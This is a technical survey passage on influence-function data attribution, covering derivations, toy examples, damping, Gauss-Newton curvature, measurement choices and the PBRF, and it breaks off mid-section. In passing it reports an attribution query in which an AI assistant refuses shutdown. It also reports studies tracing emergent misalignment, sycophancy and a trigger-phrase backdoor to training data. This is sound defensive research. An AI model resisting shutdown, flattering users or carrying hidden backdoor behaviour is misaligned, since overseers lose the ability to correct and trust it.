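# Unsolved problems in influence-function data attribution: what is estimated, when the approximations hold, and what the scores can support

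## What an influence function computes

Training data attribution tries to find which training examples pushed a model towards a particular behaviour, and how strongly. The behaviour might be a spam filter letting one message through, or a language model answering a prompt in an unexpected way. Influence functions are one family of attribution methods. They come from statistics, and they estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without refitting the model.

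*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits the subject into three choices: which behaviour to attribute, which units of training data to attribute it to, and how to measure the influence. The units can be as small as a token or as large as a whole domain of text, though most of the literature uses single examples. Specifying the behaviour requires a query and a measurement function. The query is the input, or the input and output, to be traced back to the training data, and the measurement function turns the model's treatment of the query into a number. One query in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) consists of a prompt that asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down and a reply in which the assistant refuses. A natural measurement there is the logarithm of the probability that the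 model gives to the reply. For a classifier, the usual measurement is the loss on a test example, which is the penalty for bad predictions that training is designed to reduce.

The most direct way to find an example's effect on the measurement is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and comparing the result with the original model. Doing this for n examples takes n more training runs, which is practical for a small regression but not for a language model.

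Statisticians had studied a small-scale version of the problem decades earlier. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, examined what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, treated as a function of the data distribution, to see how robust the estimator is to small changes. Cook and others developed related diagnostics for finding the observations that most affect a regression. Not everyone thought the two lines of work fit together, and Cook (1986) suspected that the influence curve might hinder more than help in judging the effect of case weights. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the technique into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

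### From a reweighted objective to a score

Write z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples, θ for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Training minimises the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ),

and θ̂ stands for the parameters at the minimum. Removal is an all-or-nothing operation, so there is nothing to differentiate yet. Koh and Liang therefore give one example z an extra weight ε and minimise

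R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The new minimiser, θ(ε), equals θ̂ at ε = 0. At ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, so θ(ε) is the solution that leave-one-out retraining would find. The remaining sum is still divided by n instead of n − 1, but a constant factor does not move the minimum. The influence function is the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0.

At a minimum the gradient, the vector of first derivatives with respect to the parameters, is zero. So for every ε on the path

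∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This is the stationarity condition. Because it holds all along the path, the derivative of its left-hand side with respect to ε is zero as well. The weight ε enters twice, once as a multiplier and once through θ(ε), and differentiating both gives

[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket drops out. What remains there is the Hessian H = ∇²R(θ̂), the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Solving for the slope,

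dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The implicit function theorem supplies the missing guarantee, namely that θ(ε) exists and is differentiable near ε = 0 when H is invertible. For a measurement m(θ), the chain rule then gives the score

dm/dε = −∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Multiplying by −1/n turns this slope into a prediction for removal: the measurement should change by about (1/n) ∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The vector ∇L(z, θ̂) points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and the minus sign reverses it, because extra weight on z moves the parameters towards a better fit of z. The inverse Hessian then rescales this movement according to the curvature of the training loss. The parameters barely shift in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small move would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, but they shift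 far in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The last factor, ∇m, extracts the part of the shift that affects the query.

Rescaling by H⁻¹ changes which training examples look helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed scores for a test image of a 7 with and without H⁻¹. Without it, every training 7 looked helpful and every training 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the dot product of any two images. When H⁻¹ was included, many of the harmful images were 7s drawn so differently from the test image that training on them made the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

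Sign conventions differ between papers, which often causes confusion. As defined above, with the loss on the query as the measurement, a positive score means that extra weight on z raises the loss, so z is harmful, and a negative score means that z is helpful. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses this convention. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) drops the minus sign so that helpful examples score positive. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the extra term from the objective instead of adding it, so removal corresponds to ε = +1/n. Replacing the loss with a log-probability also flips the sign. These choices don't affect the prediction for a removal, but comparing raw scores from two papers requires checking their conventions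 first.

### Removing one number from four

Suppose we fit a model with a single parameter θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, using the loss ½(x − θ)² on each number x. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so the fitted value is θ̂ = 4. We want to know how far the fitted value would move if we removed 10 and refitted the model.

Retraining is easy here. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the exact change is −2.

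The influence function uses the gradient of the loss on 10, which is θ̂ − 10 = −6. Each loss has second derivative 1, so their average does too, and H = 1. The slope is therefore −(1)(−6) = 6. Removing 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the predicted change is 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5.

The missing half is the error of a first-order step. In this example the whole path has a formula,

θ(ε) = 4 + 6ε/(1 + ε),

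and the influence function keeps only 4 + 6ε, the straight line that touches the path at ε = 0. The neglected denominator has a plain meaning. Taking 10 out of the objective removes its pull on the fit, and it also removes the curvature that 10 contributed, leaving 3/4 where there was 1. The influence function accounts for the pull but goes on dividing by the old curvature. Dividing −1.5 by 3/4 recovers −2.

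That correction amounts to a Newton step, a jump to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss on the remaining data. It is exact for the mean because the loss is quadratic. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, compare the two estimates for convex problems more generally. For logistic regression with Gaussian features, they prove upper and lower error bounds that match up to polylogarithmic factors, and use them to explain why the Newton step is markedly more accurate in some regimes.

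For a mean, the gap shrinks quickly as the amount of data grows. The exact change is (θ̂ − x)/(n − 1) and the influence estimate is (θ̂ − x)/n, so the estimate falls short by 1/n of the exact change, which is 25% with four numbers and 0.1% with a thousand.

Scoring a query adds a second approximation, because the chain rule also treats the measurement as a linear function of the parameter. Suppose the measurement is the loss on the value 2, which is ½(2 − 4)² = 2 for the original fit. Its gradient at θ̂ is 2, so the score is 2 × 6 = 12. The positive score marks the training point as harmful, and the predicted change in loss on removal is −3, which would leave an impossible loss of −1. The true change is −2, since the new fit is exactly 2. The method underestimates the size of the change in the parameter but overestimates the size of the change in the loss.

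### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes a twice-differentiable training loss and four further conditions: the loss has a unique minimum, training reaches it, the Hessian there is invertible, and the change in the training example's weight is small. These assumptions all hold for estimating a mean and for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. In neural networks, each of the four conditions is doubtful for a different reason.

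Uniqueness matters because "the parameters after removal" could otherwise refer to more than one solution. *Concept Influence* (2026) traces the assumption of a unique global minimum back to robust statistics. Neural networks have many equally good minima, partly because exchanging two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function. Bae and colleagues point out that when a network has more parameters than training examples, the minimum that training reaches depends on where it started. A weaker condition is enough for the derivative to exist. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) starts from a local minimum with an invertible Hessian, where the implicit function theorem guarantees one minimiser within some neighbourhood. The derivative describes how that particular solution moves, but a fresh training run may well end up in another neighbourhood.

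The second condition, convergence, is needed because the derivation sets the gradient of R to zero at θ̂. Developers often stop training earlier, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. If they then remove an example and resume training, much of the change in the parameters comes from the extra training rather than the removal. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum the formula still agrees approximately with a single Newton step after reweighting, up to a shift that is the same for every example, but this agreement is not guaranteed far from a minimum.

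H has no inverse when the loss is flat in some direction, because one of its eigenvalues, which measure curvature along its principal directions, is then zero. An eigenvalue of 0.001 is also a problem, since H⁻¹ multiplies any component along that direction by a thousand. If an eigenvalue is negative, H may still have an inverse, but the loss curves downward in that direction, so the parameters are not at a minimum and the slope no longer describes the solution of any minimisation. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), the loss landscapes of neural networks are often singular or negatively curved.

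A perturbation of weight 1/n is tiny when n is in the millions, but the network's response to it may not be, because the parameters can move far along a nearly flat direction and the network is nonlinear in them. People also often ask about more than one example at a time. Koh and Liang left open how to handle the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as the patients of one hospital, since the method relies on the model not changing much.

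Kinks in the loss were the easiest difficulty to work around, at least in a small case. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, whose hinge loss has a corner, and found that influence functions considerably overestimated the effects of removing training examples. When they kept the same trained model but computed the scores with a smoothed hinge loss, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.95 with those measured by retraining.

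### Damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian

The usual fix for a Hessian without a usable inverse is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal and inverts H + λI instead, where I is the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue rises by λ, so a large enough λ makes all of them positive. Koh and Liang tried this on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 iterations. With λ = 0.01, the predicted changes in loss for the 100 most influential examples had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured after removing each example and continuing training from the existing parameters. But Mucsányi and colleagues observe that the points form two clusters that follow the overall trend, and that predicted and measured changes have little correlation within either cluster. Later comparisons with leave-one-out retraining in neural networks often found poor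 agreement.

Damping also changes what the formula describes, because adding λ to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the reweighted objective, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. In the example with four numbers, λ = 1 doubles the curvature and halves the predicted change from −1.5 to −0.75. The Hessian there was already invertible, so damping only made the estimate less accurate. For a network some damping is unavoidable, and Deng and colleagues note that choosing λ is difficult without a clear ground truth to tune it against.

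The other repair replaces H altogether. A network's loss depends on its parameters in two stages: the parameters determine the outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. Differentiating twice therefore produces two terms, one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs and one from the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, keeps the first and drops the second:

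G = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Bᵢ Jᵢ,

where Jᵢ holds the first derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Bᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. For squared error and cross-entropy, the standard losses for regression and classification, Bᵢ has no negative eigenvalues, and then neither has G.

One parameter is enough to see the difference. Let the network's output be θ², the target 4 and the loss ½(θ² − 4)². At θ = 1 the true second derivative is −2, while the Gauss-Newton value is (2θ)² = 4. At θ = 2, where the output hits the target, both equal 16. The dropped term is proportional to the remaining error, so the substitution is harmless for a model that fits its data exactly and can be drastic for one that does not. G can still have zero eigenvalues, so practitioners usually damp it too, which gives the score that Zhu and Cangelosi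 present as the practical form:

dm/dε ≈ −∇m(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

evaluated at whatever parameters θ training happened to stop at.

The formula began as a shortcut for leave-one-out retraining, but what it estimates after these repairs is an open question. It is also unclear how accurately it can be computed, since nobody can store, let alone invert, a matrix with a row and a column for each of several billion parameters. How much error is acceptable depends on how the score will be used. A researcher looking for suggestive examples can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable to a contributor whose payment depends on the score.

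## Which behaviour of the model is being explained

An example's influence depends on what is measured on the trained model, even when it is computed by leave-one-out retraining. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines influence using a measurement function but no derivative or Hessian, so this dependence exists before any approximation is made. *MAGIC* (2025) allows the measurement to be any function that maps a trained model to a number, so two people can retrain perfectly, measure different things and disagree about which example mattered most. The influence function depends on the choice of measurement through its gradient, ∇m.

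### One wrong answer, several measurements

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it replies, "Thank you for asking! The capital is Sydney." The reply is polite but wrong, since the capital is Canberra.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on the whole reply is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, a training example's influence on the reply is the sum of its influences on each token, including those in the greeting as well as the city's name. An investigator who cares only about the city could measure log p(Sydney) at the position where the name appears, or log p(Sydney) minus log p(Canberra) at that position. Another option is to measure how strongly the model activates a direction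 inside the network associated with, for example, popular misconceptions.

The table gives invented results for exact retraining. Each entry is the change in the measurement after removing one training example, so the most negative entry in a column marks the example that most supported the behaviour.

| Removed example | Whole reply | "Sydney" alone | "Sydney" minus "Canberra" | Misconception direction |
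|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service greeting | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel guide to both cities | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Forum post calling Sydney the capital | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Post repeating an unrelated popular error | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.40 |

A different example ranks first in each column, and all four rankings are correct for what they measure. The greeting ranks first for the whole reply because the model learned its opening phrase from it, and that phrase dominates the reply's log-probability. The travel guide makes both city names more likely, so it ranks first for "Sydney" alone, but its effect nearly cancels in the contrast. The forum post ranks first in the contrast because it makes one city name more likely at the expense of the other. The last column is in units of activation, so its numbers can't be compared with the rest.

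For classifiers, researchers often use a logit margin, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This compares the correct class with all the others combined. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the negative of this margin for its classifiers and the training loss for the language model GPT-2. It notes that some measurement functions work better in practice than others.

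Switching from log p to the log-odds cannot reorder the training examples for a single prediction, because both rise with p. To first order, the switch multiplies every score by 1/(1 − p). This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.99, so confident predictions weigh far more in an average over several predictions. Switching to a margin between two named classes, such as the table's contrast log p(Sydney) − log p(Canberra), can change the order even for one prediction.

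Influence functions sometimes predict a change in one measurement better when the formula uses a different one. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) tested predictions of how retraining an image generator that works by removing noise would change the log-probability of an image, or a lower bound on it. The gradient of the training loss gave better predictions than the gradient of the quantity being predicted. Such a substitute can be useful, but showing that it works requires retraining the model and measuring the real target.

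The choice of which behaviour to explain also arises for single tokens. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares two kinds of per-token score for a completion that begins "My objective function is". One gives each training token's influence on the entire completion, while the other relates individual training tokens to individual completion tokens, such as "services" in a training document to "services" and "serving" in the completion. The results differ, and the paper says this is probably because the two scores are defined differently.

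### Contrasts between two answers

A contrastive query names the alternative that the model might have produced. *Under the Influence* defines the influence contrast of a training example z as

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻),

where s⁺ is a correct sentence, s⁻ is an incorrect one, and the two differ only in the property under study. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" form such a pair. A training example that helps both equally, perhaps because it is about boys or injuries, gets a contrast of zero. In the paper's experiments, ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough for two of the four grammatical properties.

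Subtracting one sentence's ordinary influence score from the other's is the same as computing one score for the difference in their log-probabilities, because the formula is linear in ∇m. Normalising the scores breaks this equivalence. *Under the Influence* uses cosines, which amounts to dividing each sentence's gradient by its norm before subtracting. Any component the two gradients share then cancels exactly only if their norms are equal.

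*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) subtracts before normalising the gradient. Each query is a triple of a prompt and two completions. In one, a woman looks out of the window and sees "an elegant tall", followed by either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". The method divides each completion's log-probability by its number of tokens, subtracts one result from the other, scales the gradient of the difference to length one and averages over many triples. Averaging is needed because the gradient for a single prompt and completion also depends on their particular wording. In a check on toxic comments, adding more triples helped less after about 32. The paper uses the method to choose examples for steering a model's activations while it generates text, so these results do not test the tracing of behaviour to training data.

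What we can learn from a contrast depends on the alternative reply. Comparing "Sydney" with "Canberra" isolates the geographical claim, comparing the courteous wrong reply with a rude wrong one isolates the politeness, and comparing it with "I don't know" isolates the willingness to guess. A long free-form answer may have dozens of reasonable alternatives, and the investigator often has to know the right answer before constructing an alternative.

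### Replacing the output with a concept

A behaviour such as flattery can take thousands of forms, and if the query is a single flattering reply, the influence scores also reflect everything else in that reply. *Concept Influence*, by Matthew Kowal and colleagues, therefore replaces the loss on the query with the activation of a direction inside the network. The direction may come from a linear probe, which separates activations on inputs that show a trait from activations on inputs that don't. It may also come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

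If a(x; θ) is the vector of activations at one layer and v is the chosen direction, the measurement is

m(θ) = vᵀa(x; θ).

The rest of the influence formula is unchanged. By the chain rule, ∇m = Jᵀv, where J contains the derivatives of the activations on x with respect to the parameters. J depends on the words of the query, so ∇m still does too.

For the main test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty school mathematics. Half of each dataset was benign. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave well outside the training topic, an effect called emergent misalignment. A language model rated how "evil" or sycophantic each fine-tuned model's replies were. The researchers used the highest-rated replies as queries, scored every training example, removed the top-scoring ones, and fine-tuned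 and rated the model again.

On Qwen, removing the examples that concept influence ranked highest reduced the evil trait more than removing those that standard influence ranked highest, on all four datasets. Concept influence also beat standard influence for sycophancy, although projection difference, which needs less compute, did best on the opinions and medical data. The summary of *Concept Influence* reports an evil score of about 1% after training on all the insecure-code data, and about 10% after training on only the most influential 10–20%. Several of the methods could find such a subset, so this result is less specific to concept influence. Llama did not become misaligned when trained on insecure code, so there was no misalignment to trace.

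For one query, changing the target changed which training data ranked highest. A fine-tuned model had answered a question about revenge with violent advice, and had also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When the training data was grouped by sparse-autoencoder features, standard influence ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest, while concept influence picked out historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. The top feature under concept influence reportedly scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature under standard influence. That ratio means little, because an activation and a loss have different units, and doubling the length of v would double every concept score.

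Scores from concept influence and standard influence had correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets and a weaker correlation on the medical data. Both methods used the same kind of curvature approximation and queries from the same source, so much of the disagreement must come from the difference in ∇m.

The same paper also tested directions found without knowing the behaviour in advance. The researchers trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce malicious output after a trigger phrase, then looked for internal features that only this training had created. Ranking examples by influence on those features gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking. The model is tiny and the backdoor crude, but the result suggests that an investigator does not always need to be able to name the concept.

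### Cheaper versions of the concept score

Concept influence takes about as long as standard influence. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with concept influence and 1,161 with standard influence, not counting the time to prepare the inverse curvature. Kowal and colleagues derive two faster methods from concept influence by a series of replacements.

The first simplification sets the Hessian to the identity matrix. Up to sign, the score becomes vᵀM∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its activations. M is the product of the query's J and the transpose of the training example's J, and it describes how a parameter update made for one input carries over to the other. Setting M to the identity as well removes the query from the calculation. The next simplification replaces the gradient with the difference between the activations on the dataset's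 response and those on the model's own response. Projecting this difference onto v gives projection difference, which took 142 seconds. Using only the activations on the dataset's response gives the vector filter, vᵀa, which took 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the time for standard influence.

Nothing guarantees that M is close to the identity in a real network, and only plausibility justifies replacing a gradient with a difference in activations. The vector filter also gives high scores to text that the model would already have produced and has little left to learn from. It worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the behaviour under test, and it gave the best results on a real chat dataset. On the faulty mathematics data, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Projection difference also became less reliable there, while the gradient-based methods held up better.

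### Errors that come with the direction

The revenge query supports the claim that a concept direction screens out irrelevant features of the output, but the direction is an estimate and can include some of those features. Suppose a probe for "evil" was trained on examples that were also mostly informal, so that its direction is v = 0.9c + 0.3e, where c is the concept and e is informality. The measurement is linear in v, so every score equals 0.9 times the influence on c plus 0.3 times the influence on e. A training example with an influence of 2 on the concept and 0 on informality scores 1.8. A harmless but very informal example, with an influence of 0 on the concept and 10 on informality, scores 3 and ranks higher.

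Averaging over more queries partly cancels the effects of accidental wording, which differs between queries, but it doesn't correct a flawed v, because every query uses the same one. A probe can also find a direction that accompanies a behaviour without helping to cause it, so removing data might lower the activation without changing the replies. The retraining experiments largely rule this out for evil and sycophancy, because the judge rated replies rather than activations. A direction for a new concept would need the same check.

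The comparison with standard influence also somewhat favours the concept method, because the judge rated the same trait that v represents, while standard influence used only a handful of replies to represent it. A contrastive loss averaged over many pairs would be a stronger baseline, but Kowal and colleagues did not include one. Dixon and colleagues did compare a contrastive influence score with a projection onto an activation direction built from the same triples. The rank correlation was only 0.317 across candidate examples and 0.504 across layers. They interpret this as evidence that influence captures information that activations miss. However, the two scores differ in target, gradients and curvature, so the low correlation does not show which of these differences is responsible.

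Some methods do not estimate the effect of retraining. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes each example by the activation at the last token of the prompt, joined to the loss gradient with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. The score is the cosine between two examples' descriptions. In a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on data with planted harmful examples, 99.6% of the examples ranked in the top ten were planted, compared with 0.1% for standard influence. The method retrieves planted examples very well, but a cosine of 0.9 does not predict how the model would behave without the example.

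### Dividing by the length of the gradient

Normalisation also changes what is being explained. Training examples that the model fits badly tend to have large gradients, so the same few can dominate the rankings for many unrelated queries. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) addresses this by limiting how much each example may change the model overall.

To first order, giving example z extra weight ε changes the query loss by |I(z)||ε| and moves the parameters a distance |ε|‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. If the parameters may move at most δ, then |ε| can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. The largest possible change in the query loss is therefore

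δ |I(z)| / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖.

For a fixed query, one version of the score ranks training examples by the size of the cosine between the query's gradient and the shift in parameters that each example causes. A second version divides the influence score by the square root of the example's influence on itself, which limits the expected squared change in the loss.

The effect was large in a small image classifier. Under standard influence, the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images came from 4,869 distinct images, and the model gave those images' labels an average probability of 0.511. Under the first version of relative influence, they came from 26,381 images, and the average probability was 0.910. For the name "Vasyukov" in a classifier of surnames by language, standard influence returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi", while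 relative influence returned "Gasyukov" and "Tsayukov".

Dividing by the length discards the size of the effect. Suppose H is the identity and the query's gradient is (1, 0). An outlier with gradient (6, 8) has an unnormalised score of magnitude 6 and a cosine of 0.6, while a typical example with gradient (2, 0) has a score of magnitude 2 and a cosine of 1. The cosine ranks the typical example first, although the predicted effect of removing the outlier is three times as large. Removal changes every example's weight by the same 1/n, whereas relative influence uses a different change in weight for each example. Multiplying by the length recovers the predicted effect of removal, but it also moves outliers back up the ranking.

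Barshan and colleagues also measured the trade-off by retraining a logistic regression for 100 test images. Removing the top example under standard influence changed the test loss by 0.0106 on average and moved the parameters by 0.039. Removing the top example under relative influence changed the test loss by 0.0084 and moved the parameters by 0.004. The difference in test loss is small compared with its uncertainty, so on this model relative influence found examples with a similar effect on test loss and about a tenth of the effect on the parameters.

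More recent work on language models has found a bias towards sentence fragments rather than outliers. In *Under the Influence*, 22% of the top-ranked sentences for factual queries to a Wikipedia-trained model had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The paper attributes this to normalisation (dividing by length), because a single mention of a name makes up most of the gradient in a very short text.

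### The sampled reply and the tendency to produce it

A language model usually draws its reply at random from the probabilities it has computed. Scoring that reply shows which training examples made that exact string more or less likely. An investigator worried about wrong answers probably wants to know about the total probability of all wrong replies instead.

Suppose the model has two ways of answering "Sydney", each with probability 0.3, and removing a training example changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5. If the model happened to sample the first wording, the log-probability of that wording falls by log 3, or about 1.1, and the example looks very influential, even though the total probability of answering "Sydney" is still 0.6.

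If B is the set of replies to a prompt x that show the behaviour, the gradient of B's total probability is the average of ∇log p(y | x) over replies y sampled from the model, with replies outside B counted as zero. Estimating this gradient requires many samples and a way to recognise the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues used their judge to pick the few most extreme replies. Selecting replies this way gives clear examples of a trait but does not measure how often it occurs.

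Even the probability of a single output may be hard to attribute. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* reports that a diffusion model's log-probability for a generated image stayed almost constant whichever half of a large training set was left out. Scores for individual training examples then have almost no change in probability to explain, although a viewer may still reasonably want to know where the image's style came from.

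## Which change to training the score predicts

The most direct test of an influence score is to retrain without the example and compare the result with the score. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, did this for networks of increasing size and found that the estimates often failed. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the scores for the test image with the highest loss correlated at 0.95 with the retraining results in a network of 2,600 parameters. In ResNet-50, a much deeper network, the correlation was 0.24.

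How well the scores matched retraining also depended on the network's width and on whether training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. One network for classifying iris flowers was small enough to compute its Hessian exactly, which removed one possible source of error. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining when it was trained with weight decay and 0.51 without. In another test on the same data, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. But for VGG13, a network tested on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.67.

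In these experiments, Basu and colleagues retrained by continuing from the trained parameters without the example, and in the larger comparisons they did so for only 6% of the original number of steps. They report that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations where they checked. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they compared only the 40 training examples with the most influence on each test image. This probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because agreement was much worse for lower-scoring examples in the small network.

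On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. Two more passes through the full training set, with nothing removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, which is enough to easily hide the effect of one photograph. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the earlier experiments and the metrics behind them, and describes the reason for the fragility as still unclear.

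### Five differences between retraining and the score

Bae and colleagues suggest that the scores are mostly accurate, but that they predict the effect of a different change to training than leave-one-out retraining. They turn leave-one-out retraining into the influence formula one step at a time and measure how much each step changes the result.

The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters (a cold start) and retraining from the trained ones (a warm start). An influence function describes a movement away from the trained parameters, so it corresponds to a warm start. The gap disappears if the loss has a unique minimum. But suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0, and two training examples. The model fits one example when a + b = 2 and the other when a = 0, so training on both ends at a = 0, b = 2. If the second example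 is then removed, a warm start stays there, because the model already fits the remaining example. A cold start raises both parameters equally and ends at a = 1, b = 1. Both models fit the remaining example perfectly, but for a query whose output is a, the warm start gives 0 and the cold start gives 1.

The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on the distance from the present parameters. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.

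The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before reaching a minimum. In the earlier example, we fitted one parameter to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the best fit was their mean, 4. Suppose training had stopped at 5. Resuming without the 10 would take the fit to 2, a change of −3. Resuming with all four numbers would take it to 4, so only −2 of that change comes from the removal. To exclude the other −1, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with a penalty on changes in the model's predictions. The stopped model already minimises this penalty, so its parameters don't change unless an example is removed. With the damping penalty included, the result is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

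A computed score still differs from the PBRF for two reasons. Linearisation error arises because the score is only a first-order approximation to the PBRF. Solver error arises because multiplying a gradient by the exact inverse of a huge matrix takes too much computation, so the experiments used LiSSA, which approximates the product with a truncated series. The paper calls only these two "errors" because a perfect calculation would remove them but not the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps.

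### The objective behind the damped score

Write θˢ for the parameters at which training stopped and f(θ, x) for the network's output on input x. Giving example z extra weight ε, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalises changes in the predictions on the training set. D is a Bregman divergence, built from the loss ℓ as a function of the output:

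D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

This is how far the loss at the new output y lies above the tangent to the loss at the old output yˢ. It is zero when the outputs agree, and it cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. For the squared error ½(y − t)², it equals ½(y − yˢ)², so the old prediction replaces the true label t. With cross-entropy, the old predicted probabilities similarly replace the label.

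The second term changes the weight of z, and the third keeps the parameters near θˢ. For removal, ε = −1/n, and part of the second term cancels against z's own entry in the first. This leaves a constant push on the prediction for z, in the direction that raises its loss, while the first term's entries for the other n − 1 examples penalize any change in their predictions. The push is proportional to the gradient of z's loss at the old output, so an example that the model fits perfectly gives no push and has zero effect under the PBRF.

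Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, set out why this objective leads to the practical influence formula. At ε = 0 only the two penalties remain. Neither can be negative and both are zero at θˢ, so θˢ is a minimiser whether or not training converged. The curvature there is exactly G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The term that G leaves out, which involves the network's own second derivatives, has the slope of D as a factor, and that slope is zero at the old outputs. Applying the implicit function theorem as before gives

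dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

So the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which only approximates the curvature of the training loss, is the exact curvature of the PBRF objective at θˢ.

The four numbers show how much damping changes the target. Here training has converged to a unique minimum, so the warm-start and non-convergence gaps are zero. The output is θ itself, θˢ = 4 and every Dᵢ is ½(θ − 4)². With λ = 1, removing the 10 means minimising

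½(θ − 4)² − ⅛(10 − θ)² + ½(θ − 4)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(θ − 4) + ¼(10 − θ) = 0, so θ = 4 − 6/7, a change of about −0.86. The damped influence estimate was −0.75, and retraining gave −2. The same calculation gives the change for other values of λ.

| Damping λ | Exact retraining | PBRF | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.86 | −0.75 |
| 9 | −2 | −0.154 | −0.150 |

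As λ rises, the influence estimate gets closer to the PBRF and the PBRF gets further from retraining. At λ = 1, most of the difference between −0.75 and −2 comes from the penalty rather than the straight-line approximation. λ therefore helps determine which change the score describes.

### What twenty deletions can establish

For each model, Bae and colleagues trained a base network on all the data, chose 20 training examples at random and removed them one at a time. The cold start repeated the original training from the same initial parameters and in the same batch order, then continued for half the original number of epochs (passes through the data). The warm start and the training on each modified objective began at the base network's trained parameters and also ran for half the original number of epochs. The damping was 0.001 in most experiments.

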